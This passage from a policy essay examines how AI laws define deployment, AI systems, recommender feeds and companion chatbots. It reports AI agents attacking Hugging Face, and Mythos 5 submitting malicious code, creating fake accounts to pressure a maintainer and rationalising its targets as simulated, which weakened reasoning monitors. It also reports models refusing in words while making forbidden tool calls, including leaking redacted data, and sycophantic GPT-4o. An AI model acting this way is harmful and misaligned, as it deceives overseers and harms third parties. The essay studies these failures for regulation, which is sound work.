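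The July test is a harder case for the EU because the Act excludes most research and testing before a model reaches the market or enters service, and a company's own use of a model counts only if it happens in the EU. But OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which Kwon and Casper read as requiring reports of serious cybersecurity breaches throughout a model's life, whether or not the company releases it. The simplest reason to require a European report would be the part played in the attack by GPT-5.6 Sol, since that model was already public.

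### OpenAI's request and what followed

In August OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, asked California to extend the law to models in training and evaluation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, quotes the proposed wording, which would require developers to monitor their models for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. They would also need stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

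This wording describes the attack on Hugging Face well, but it fits the conduct in May poorly, because the agents were then misusing OpenAI's own systems. A report on that conduct would have been more useful. If the law had required one within 15 days of the discovery in late May, the state would have received it by mid-June, about four weeks before the attack. Officials might not have understood it any better than OpenAI's leaders did, but someone at the company would have had to decide whether the event was serious. The proposed wording would also leave out a model that sabotaged its developer's safety research, since such sabotage harms no third party's security.

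Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, which would need new staff, monitoring tools and review committees. He also accepted that the rules' protections may be necessary. OpenAI itself had argued in 2025 that early-stage teams often cannot absorb the costs of regulation.

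How serious this objection is depends on who would have the new duty. California requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but only those with high revenue must have a safety framework. Limiting the monitoring duty to high-revenue developers would spare start-ups, but it would also exempt a well-funded start-up whose unreleased model could attack other companies as effectively as a larger developer's.

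U.S. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas has introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act. According to PYMNTS, a financial news site, the bill would require companies to tell the Department of Commerce within seven days about certain dangerous incidents, including attempts by a model to evade human oversight. Because it includes attempts, the bill could cover the conduct in May as well as the July attack.

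Congress could also override state laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting by passing the proposed FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the sponsor's summary of the bill names the laws of California, New York and Illinois. If it passed, the federal definition of an incident would matter more than any amendment in California, and a gap in that definition would apply nationwide.

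### Hosted access and published weights

Deployment to outsiders is a coarse category too. SB 53's definition treats "use" and "copying" alike, although a developer has much less control once others have copied its model. With hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's computers and customers send requests to them. The developer can block a dangerous user, add a filter or withdraw the model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the new version flattered users too much.

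If the developer publishes the weights, it can do none of this to copies people have downloaded. Even a limited release can become permanent. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to selected researchers, and within about two weeks someone had leaked them to the public.

Suppose a model has a flaw that causes 10 units of harm a month. If the model is hosted and the developer discovers and fixes the flaw after one month, the total harm is 10 units. If the weights are published and people keep using the flawed version for two years, the total is 240 units, even if the developer discovers the flaw just as quickly. In this example, finding and fixing the flaw before release would therefore prevent 24 times as much harm for the published weights.

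California's rules don't distinguish between hosted models and models with published weights. Developers must publish the same information about both, including the model's languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on its use, but they don't have to say whether outsiders can download the weights. They may also wait until the day of release to publish the report, after which they can still correct a hosted model but can't recall published weights.

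Publishing a model's weights has advantages. Researchers can examine and modify the model itself, and a hospital can run it without sending patient records to another company. The developer also can't take the model away from its users, but this makes mistakes permanent. That permanence is a reason to test more before publication, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but not to treat every published model as dangerous. A weak model that anyone can download may do far less harm than a powerful one available only through a company's website.

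### Four questions in place of one label

Regulators could learn more by asking who has access to a model, what it can affect, which safeguards are active, and whether the company can undo the step it is taking. The table applies these questions to four typical cases.

| Case | "Deployed" in California? | Who has access? | What can it touch? | Which safeguards are on? | Can the company undo it? |
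|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research model in a hacking test | No | The company's testers | Code and some internal services | Few | It can stop the model but can't reverse a break-in |
| Coding agent for the company's staff | No | Employees | The company's code and perhaps its training runs | Often fewer than in public products | Partly |
| Hosted public chatbot | Yes | Anyone with an account | Text and any tools the user connects | The full set | Yes, by withdrawing access |
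| Published weights | Yes | Anyone | Whatever the user connects | Any that the user keeps | No |

The question of who has access is closest to today's legal definitions but the least helpful for the July attack. By that measure, the test would look like the safest of the four cases, because only OpenAI's own testers could use the research model. No user had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face.

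Asking what a model can access would work better than asking whether it has been deployed, but before the attack OpenAI would have honestly answered that its models had no internet access. A regulator would need to ask what a model could reach if one barrier failed. Many tests would then look riskier than their designers intended, because companies often connect test environments to other internal services for convenience.

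The question about safeguards has the strongest evidence. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise the company's infrastructure during the same hacking test. With the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring system, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made both measurements, so these safeguards may work less well against a new kind of misbehaviour. Still, a company knows which safeguards it has switched off, and a regulator could check that fairly easily.

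Forbidding developers to switch safeguards off would be a mistake, though, because they need to know how well a model can hack before they release it, and a filter that blocks hacking hides this. A better rule would require stronger isolation and closer monitoring whenever the usual safeguards are off.

Asking whether a step can be undone is most useful for decisions about weights. The theft of an unreleased model is so serious because the thief's copy is as permanent as a published one. The question is less useful for agents, since OpenAI could stop its research model and lock away the weights but could not undo the break-in.

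OpenAI's new internal rules already combine two of these questions with a measure of ability. The company now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all reinforcement learning and evaluations where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For models in the class of its successor, Astra, the requirement covers every use with tools. These rules apply whether or not customers have access to the model. A company could avoid a similar legal duty by removing a model's tools, but a coding agent that can't run code is much less useful and much less able to attack anyone.

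### When a later release makes things worse

Rules that apply only at release can also encourage companies to keep their best models to themselves. A developer that must pass a demanding test before selling a model, but not before using it internally, may delay the release and keep using the model in the meantime.

Suppose a developer finishes a better model every four months and releases each one two months later. The public then has the newest model half the time and is one model behind the other half. If stricter tests extend the delay to eight months, the public is always two models behind. Faster research can also widen the gap. If AI agents speed up the developer's research so that it finishes a model every two months, the public is always one model behind, even with the original two-month delay.

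Arnold and Llerena expect the gap to widen for this second reason, and companies have said they want AI to do more of their research. Kwon and Casper quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying that Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude". A flaw in an internal model could then affect later models before anyone outside the company could notice it.

Delaying release is often still the right choice. Making OpenAI's research model public in July would have narrowed the gap, but it would also have given its hacking ability to anyone who wanted it. Pausing training avoids this dilemma because it holds back internal and public models together. OpenAI did pause some of its reinforcement learning after the attack, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

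Legislators could reduce the incentive to delay by requiring companies to report on a fixed schedule about their most capable models, released or not. METR has argued, according to Arnold and Llerena, that periodic reports would also spare companies from rushing their assessments just before a launch. California's quarterly summaries already follow a fixed schedule, but the law would have to require the assessments themselves and make clear that they cover training and testing as well as everyday use.

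## "AI system": answers and actions under one definition

A public chatbot and a coding agent inside a company can run on the same model, and the EU's AI Act calls both "AI systems". Article 3(1), quoted in full in *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works out from its input what output to produce. The listed examples of output are "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", and they can affect either the physical world or a digital one. The definition does not attach different duties to different kinds of output. It covers both a system that suggests a discount to a shopkeeper and one that grants the discount to a customer.

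Most of the Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls within one of eight listed areas. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents are AI systems but not necessarily high-risk ones. Few of these duties may therefore apply to an agent that spends its user's money, although the developer of the underlying model has some duties if that model poses a systemic risk. They also argue that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable once it is in use. Those risks can change quickly, for example when a user connects a chatbot to a bank account.

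The Act normally treats a surgical robot as high-risk because it is a medical product, while a deepfake mainly needs a label. Ning and Ding (2026) therefore exaggerate when they complain in *Beyond Tools and Persons* that the Act treats a surgical robot and a deepfake generator as comparable. But the Act separates them by product type and purpose, which doesn't help with a general agent that can write a poem or send a payment.

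### How an answer becomes an act

A language model produces text, whatever happens to the text afterwards. Suppose a school uses one as an assistant, and the model outputs that a student should get an A.

With no tools connected, the model writes this as a sentence and a teacher reads it. She can check the exam paper, and the grade stays the same unless she changes it. If the model is wrong, she loses a few minutes.

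The school could instead give the model a list of tools, including one that changes grades. The model can then write a tool call, a line of text in a fixed format containing the tool's name, the student's number and the new grade. Software around the model recognises the format and passes the call to the school's records program. No person has to read the call, though the software could block it if, for example, it lacks a teacher's approval number.

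If nothing blocks the call, the records program changes the grade in a fraction of a second. The school can change it back if someone notices the error. If the program has already sent a transcript to a university, the school also needs the university's help. Other acts are harder to undo. A bank may not be able to recover a payment, and the disclosure of a medical record can't be reversed once a stranger has read it.

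The model is the same throughout, with the same weights and training compute. The school moves from answers to actions by changing the software around the model, and neither the EU's definition nor a compute threshold distinguishes between the two.

A small experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues describe shows why the difference between answers and actions matters. Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine, including the stock and prices. Claude's strangest output, a proposal to deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, cost nothing. Its discounts looked ordinary but lost money because the software carried them out. In a later trial at the Wall Street Journal, the system lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation.

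### Refusing in words, acting with tools

Developers mostly train and test refusals in text. Several studies from 2026 suggest that regulators can't rely on those tests for agents, because a model that refuses a request in conversation may still carry it out with tools.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six commercial and open models simulated tools with access to sensitive data in fields such as pharmaceuticals, law and education. They recorded the models' words and tool calls in 17,420 interactions, in most of which the user tried to obtain data they shouldn't have. Sometimes a model made a forbidden call but then refused the request in its final reply. This happened 219 times even when the instructions told the models to check that every action was authorised, in about 5 percent of the harmful interactions with those instructions.

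The mismatch was much worse when the instructions encouraged tool use. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then refused in words 266 times but made a forbidden tool call in 211 of those cases. In some interactions it redacted personal details such as social security numbers in its reply but put the real ones into the tool call, so anyone who read only the reply would have thought the model was protecting people's privacy.

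Some of these models may have looked up the data first and refused afterwards. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) observed agents that refused a harmful task only after several steps. When an agent with tools refuses late, its earlier calls have already run, whereas in a conversation even a refusal in the last sentence can be in time if the model hasn't yet written anything dangerous.

The differences between models are also easy to misread, because a model can avoid forbidden calls by not acting. With neutral instructions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80 percent of harmful interactions, compared with 21 to 33 percent for the other five models. Claude's advantage came mainly from acting less often, as it used no tool in 74 percent of its interactions. Among interactions with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11 to 24 percent of the time.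 A customer who buys an agent to get work done might instruct it to act more.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,304 prompts in matched sets, so that each request appears once as plain conversation and twice with tools available. It tests five open-weight models and looks only at the harmful requests that a model had refused in conversation.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in conversation | Share of those that led to an unsafe tool call | The same share with safety instructions |
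|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

A text-only test would rate Qwen and Llama as equally safe, but Qwen went on to make an unsafe tool call more than twice as often as Llama. Safety instructions helped every model but did not close the gap between text answers and tool calls for any of them. Part of the gap may come from the wording, because the versions with tools also named them.

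Gupta and colleagues then identified a pattern of activity inside the models associated with refusing in conversation, and found that it was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring it to its usual strength removed only 13 to 34 percent of the unsafe calls in four models, and 90 percent in Gemma, almost entirely because Gemma stopped making calls. At least 80 percent of the calls the models still made were unsafe. What the models had learned about refusing seemed to affect whether they made calls much more than how safe those calls were.

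Agents that operate a computer through its screen have a related weakness. *SEAM* (2026) tested them on tasks in which the danger was visible only on the screen. Without step-by-step reasoning, the open-weight and flagship models carried out the harm in 71 to 92 percent of these tasks. When the user's instruction included one sentence describing the danger, harmful actions fell to between 1 and 22 percent for all the general-purpose models, so the models could recognise the danger once it was described. Another group of proprietary models caused harm far less often but also left much of the harmless work undone.

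Some evidence points to a smaller gap between models' answers and their actions. In *Lumen-bench* (2026), 8.6 percent of 16,822 cases with substantive tool calls combined a harmful action with a verbal refusal or objection. In 86 percent, the model complied, which a text-only test might well have predicted. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made no substantive calls. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) found that three models always promised to follow a policy and broke it under pressure in only 3 to 6 percent of runs.

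Testing only an agent's first response can also make it look more dangerous than it is. Some of the phone-operating agents in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) accepted a harmful task at the first step but refused partway through. Because the error can go in either direction, a regulator can't correct a text score by subtracting a fixed amount, and an agent needs testing with the kinds of tools it will have.

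### The UK institute's incident

People can judge an act wrong and then commit it. According to *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), the relation between moral judgement and moral action has been a central problem in moral psychology since 1980. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) came across a serious case in which an AI model judged an act wrong and then committed it.

UK AISI gave several models a hacking exercise in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It left the open internet accessible and switched off some safety filters to see what the models could do. Its *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine such runs out of 43 for its own model, Claude Mythos 5.

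In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. It then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes the project accepts, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants. The maintainer did not accept the code, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", and AISI acknowledged that its test design had partly enabled it.

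Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated characters. If it had believed this for good reason, the test would be mainly at fault. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) checked this by replaying the incident. Agents on long tasks regularly summarise their work and continue from the summary. The team took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 then continued from there with simulated tools, so it could not harm anyone. Separately, the team asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

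After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would do harm and exceed its task. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12 percent). The explicit ban thus reduced attacks far more than the model's own judgement did.

Järviniemi and colleagues found the same mismatch in six of the seven models they compared. Its size depended on the question, and when they asked only whether the maintainer was real, it was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

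Mythos 5's reasoning was also biased. It often inferred that the maintainer was an AI from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in the software project, although a human who used such an assistant would have had the same file. All 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the team listed supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have allowed the model to continue. This bias weakens the monitoring of a model's written reasoning, a safeguard that had looked promising after the attack on Hugging Face. After a similar incident of its own, Anthropic judged that one of its monitors would probably not have raised an alarm, because the model's reasoning made its actions seem acceptable.

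The team then built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how common such attacks were. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent. The other four models did so in 1 percent or less. Astra's result is hard to interpret because the model usually stated that its tools' responses were fabricated. Anthropic's newer models behaved much better than Mythos 5, but they suspected far more often that someone was testing their conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether better training or this suspicion explained the improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the explanation.

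When Mythos 5 stopped short of an attack, its stated reason was usually a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open an account. For Opus 5 and several other models, the stated reason was more often that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. For a model like Mythos 5, limiting what its output can reach may prevent more harm than improving its statements about ethics.

### Dangerous text and chained channels

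A law that put strict duties on actions and light ones on answers would still miss some of the worst cases. Instructions for making a biological weapon are only text, but they can't be taken back once someone has read them. Having a person read the output is a good safeguard against a model's mistakes, but it doesn't help when that person intends harm. Text can also harm someone who never sees it, such as the man ChatGPT falsely described as a murderer, and a flattering chatbot can harm a willing reader. The difference between acting and writing can therefore justify additional duties for systems that act, but not an exemption for systems that only write.

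Channels are also easy to combine. Mythos 5 used its tools to post messages meant to persuade a person to approve the code. An inspector who looked only at the last step would have seen a human decision. Similarly, Cartagena and Teixeira cite experiments in which sequences of individually harmless tool calls added up to a harmful result, and more than 90 percent of these attacks succeeded.

A company could exploit this by adding a person to the process for appearance's sake. A clerk who approves 500 payments an hour has about seven seconds for each, so the system in effect decides, even though on paper it only makes recommendations.

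A rule based on what happens if nobody intervenes would be harder to evade. A payment that a chatbot recommends is made only if the user acts, whereas an agent's call to a payment tool sends the money unless someone stops it. The clerk is a difficult case even under this rule because he intervenes 500 times an hour, so a regulator would also have to ask how often he says no.

The rule would make the software between the call and its execution a convenient place for safeguards. Cartagena and Teixeira tested programs that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from the tools' responses. With neutral instructions, the share of interactions in which a model revealed private data fell by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, so the safeguard has to stay in place as long as the agent runs. The safeguard would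 not have detected a harmful sequence of permitted calls, and it does nothing about dangerous text.

### Utah's rules for prescriptions

Utah has tried a rule that depends on what a system's output does. A state-approved pilot that began on 5 October 2026 lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions.

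Both systems produce prescriptions, but for a renewal, a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, and the patient has usually taken it for some time. For a new prescription, the AI has to make the diagnosis and choose the drug itself, and it has fewer drugs to choose from. Utah allows renewals of nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions, while Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

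Oversight of Nolla's AI loosens in stages. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the AI's decisions after it has made them. After that, they check a weekly sample.

The important change comes after the hundredth patient. Until then, a patient gets no prescription unless the physician acts, so the AI is in effect making a recommendation. After that, the prescription goes out unless someone stops it, so the output has become a decision even though it looks the same. Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act lists both "recommendations" and "decisions" as outputs of an "AI system", so it would apply the same label before and after the change.

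Suppose that the AI chooses wrongly for one patient in 100, independently each time, and that physicians recognise every error. The chance that it gets through the first 100 patients without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, and the chance for the first 500 is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 percent. The two stages together would almost certainly reveal a fault this common. But if the AI made a dangerous mistake for one patient in 10,000, it would have a 95 percent chance of getting through all 500 without making one.

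The short list of drugs deals with part of that problem. A wrong skin cream will rarely do as much damage as a wrong heart medicine, and the patient can stop using it. The review stages catch common errors, and the list limits the harm from errors too rare for them to catch. A pilot that relaxed the list and the reviews together would lose both protections. The patient counts would also mean less if the company replaced its model partway through, because the first 500 cases would provide little evidence about the new model.

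Utah could write such rules because it knew in advance what the AI would produce. A general agent may have hundreds of tools, and no state could prepare a list for each. But the company that connects the tools knows what they are. A law could require it to sort them by whether their effects are reversible, and to keep human approval for those with irreversible effects.

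## "Recommender system" and "companion chatbot": what the system is optimised for

Requiring human approval for irreversible actions would do little to prevent harm from a social media feed or a chatbot that keeps a lonely teenager company, because both only put words and pictures on a screen. How much harm they do depends partly on what they are optimised for, such as how long people look at a post or whether they are glad they saw it. The EU's Digital Services Act and two Californian laws, SB 976 and SB 243, have special rules for such systems, but these rules depend mostly on features other than what the system is optimised for.

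### Personal data, disclosure and function

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, defines a "recommender system" as any fully or partly automated system that a platform uses to suggest specific information to users or set the order in which they see it. The label covers both a video feed tuned to keep people watching and a marketplace tool that sorts kettles by price.

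Article 27, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires platforms to explain the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and any options users have for changing those parameters. Under Article 38, platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users must also offer an option that doesn't rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests. A platform can therefore maximise the time people spend on it if it discloses this, and its option without profiling could still show whatever keeps the average user there longest.

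California's 2024 law SB 976 prohibits giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's verifiable consent, according to the California Attorney General's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)*. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* that the term means a personalised stream built from a user's past behaviour. The law also turns personalisation off by default for minors and limits their default feed to an hour a day. They can still search, follow accounts and read posts in chronological order.

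The definition of "addictive feed" depends on the use of personal data, although the word "addictive" suggests a harmful optimisation target. It would cover a feed that used a girl's history to find posts she would later call worthwhile, but not a list of the day's angriest arguments that was the same for everyone.

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines a companion chatbot by what it can do. It must give "adaptive, human-like responses" and be able to meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The definition excludes bots that only handle customer service or technical help, and video-game characters that can talk only about the game. Such a character would be exempt even if it were designed to keep children playing past midnight, while a chatbot trained purely for accuracy would be covered if it was friendly enough to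 keep someone company.

Operators must tell users that a companion chatbot isn't human if users might reasonably think it is. Operators must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them to take a break at least every three hours and take reasonable steps to block sexual images. A company has the same duties whether it trained the chatbot to be accurate or to prolong conversations.

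An earlier draft of the bill came closer to addressing what the chatbots are optimised for. A clause since deleted, shown on the bill's CalMatters page, would have required reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, or from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". James Steyer, head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, complained that industry pressure had left the law "heavily watered down", according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*.

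California went further on 10 September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed two more laws. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that SB 1119 limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Public Citizen's state bill tracker, *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, classifies SB 243 as protecting minors from "extreme harms" and SB 1119 as protecting them from "manipulative features". The second description is closer to what the system is optimised for, because a feature that manipulates a child into staying usually serves some measure of engagement.

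The other new law, AB 1709, requires social media companies either to stop offering "addictive" tools such as infinite scroll and autoplay to users under 16 or to keep those users off the platform. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, its drafters took the definition of covered services from SB 976. They reused a category designed for parental consent to decide which services might have to exclude children.

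### How a feed chooses posts

Many large feeds rank posts with a weighted sum. For each post, software predicts how likely the user is to react in various ways, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds up the results:

score = Σ wₖ × pₖ

In this formula, each k is a kind of reaction, such as clicking or replying, pₖ is the predicted probability that this user will react to this post in that way, and wₖ is the weight the company gives that reaction. The posts with the highest scores appear first. According to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), Twitter's algorithm in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of reaction, including replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The probabilities come from data about people's behaviour, but the company chooses the weights, which determine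 much of what the system is optimised for.

Suppose a feed has two posts to offer. Post A mocks the political party the user dislikes, and in post B a neighbour explains how to mend a puncture. The software makes these predictions:

| Post | Chance of a click | Chance of a reply | Chance the user would say "I want to see posts like this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (mockery) | 20% | 8% | 30% |
| B (puncture) | 15% | 2% | 60% |

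If a click has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10, post A scores 0.20 + 0.80 = 1.00 and post B scores 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35. The mockery goes first. The company could also give weight to stated preferences, meaning what users say they want to see:

| Weights for click, reply and stated preference | Score of A | Score of B | First in the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 10, 0 | 1.00 | 0.35 | A |
| 1, 10, 2 | 1.60 | 1.55 | A |
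| 1, 10, 3 | 1.90 | 2.15 | B |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | B |

The posts swap places when the third weight passes about 2.2. At a weight of 2 or 3, replies matter most, stated preferences come second and clicks come last. Article 27 requires plain language, so the platform could describe its parameters in that order and keep the same terms and conditions at both weights, although the user would see a different post first. SB 976 would also treat the two feeds the same, because both use the user's history to make predictions.

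### Engagement against stated preferences

Milli and colleagues made a similar comparison with real tweets. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each one, they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated the tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like these.

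The team measured differences in standard deviations (SD) of the ratings of the chronological tweets. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24 SD), and they left readers feeling worse about that side (0.17 SD). Participants liked the algorithm's tweets very slightly better overall (0.06 SD), but they liked its political tweets less than the chronological ones (0.18 SD). Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so it increased engagement partly with political tweets that people said they didn't want.

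Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each person from the ten tweets that person had rated best. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement timeline, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Ranking by stated preferences can therefore mean that people hear less from those they disagree with. When the team chose the less hostile tweet among equally rated ones, hostility fell sharply without reducing exposure to the other side. Each timeline drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked, so a platform with millions of posts to choose from might get better results.

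These ratings show how people felt about single tweets, not whether a different feed changes their attitudes. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested this on X (formerly Twitter) with 1,256 people during the 2024 US election campaign. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. Participants installed a browser extension that, for a week, moved hostile posts down in some people's feeds and added more of them to others'. Control groups kept their usual feeds.

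Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with about three years of the long-term growth in hostility between American parties. Anger and sadness also changed while participants used the feed, but the team found no significant effect on emotions in the survey afterwards.

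The experiment moved one kind of content and left the rest of X's ranking in place, so X was still optimising for the same thing. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram removed the engagement target altogether by giving people chronological feeds during the 2020 election, and they found no effect on polarisation. The evidence that hostile posts affect people is therefore better than the evidence that changing the target would help. But the earlier experiments may have missed a slower effect. Milli and colleagues point out that a ranking algorithm also influences what people write, and a participant who switches to a chronological feed still reads posts by people writing for the old algorithm.

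In Piccardi's experiment, moving hostile posts did not significantly change how long people spent on X or how often they shared and liked posts. Hostile posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones, but political posts overall got more than other posts. A feed that maximises engagement could therefore show people more hostile posts just by showing them more political posts.

### A chatbot that tried to please

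Reinforcement learning for chatbots similarly scores each answer by combining several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, safe and helpful and whether users like it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the signals and their weights shape the model's behaviour.

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the model flattered users too much. The model's sycophancy, or eagerness to please, also led it to validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The company's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy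 in check.

User approval was only one of several signals, and a useful one, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A regulator who read a list of OpenAI's targets would have found nothing alarming. A thumbs-up is also a kind of stated preference. Milli's timelines became less angry when they followed what people said they liked, but GPT-4o became worse when its training gave more weight to users' approval. One difference is that people write tweets before the algorithm ranks them, while a chatbot can learn to write whatever earns the user's approval.

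Before the release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It has since added such tests to its review process.

### Training for persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared the effect of an optimisation target with the effects of model size and access to personal data. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to change their minds. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The team then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models had made.

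Ten times as much training compute made a model about 1.6 points more persuasive. Personalisation, such as telling the model about a participant's initial views, added only 0.4 points on average. Training for persuasion could add more, depending on the method.

One method used a reward model, trained on earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot drafted at least twelve replies at each turn, and the software sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. In the other, the team fine-tuned the chatbot on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The table also compares the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which were probably the same size but differed in the later training OpenAI gave them.

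| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks the replies (open-weight models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (open-weight models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Newer GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |

The reward model and the fine-tuning were both meant to make the chatbots more persuasive. The reward model did so but also made them less accurate, while the fine-tuning made them more accurate and hardly more persuasive. A legal category for "systems optimised for persuasion" would include chatbots trained either way. It would probably leave out the newer GPT-4o, which OpenAI trained as a general assistant, although that model had the largest gain in persuasion and the largest loss of accuracy.

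The reward model also improved the chatbots without changing their weights, by choosing among replies they had already written. A rule that examined how a company had trained its chatbot could miss this step. With the reward model, Meta's 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 became at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, whose training had taken an estimated 50 times as much compute.

The loss of accuracy seems to have been a by-product. The models persuaded people mainly by giving many facts and figures, and models that made more claims tended to get more of them wrong. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. They estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would shift opinions by 15.9 points and get 29.7 percent of its claims wrong, compared with 16 percent on average.

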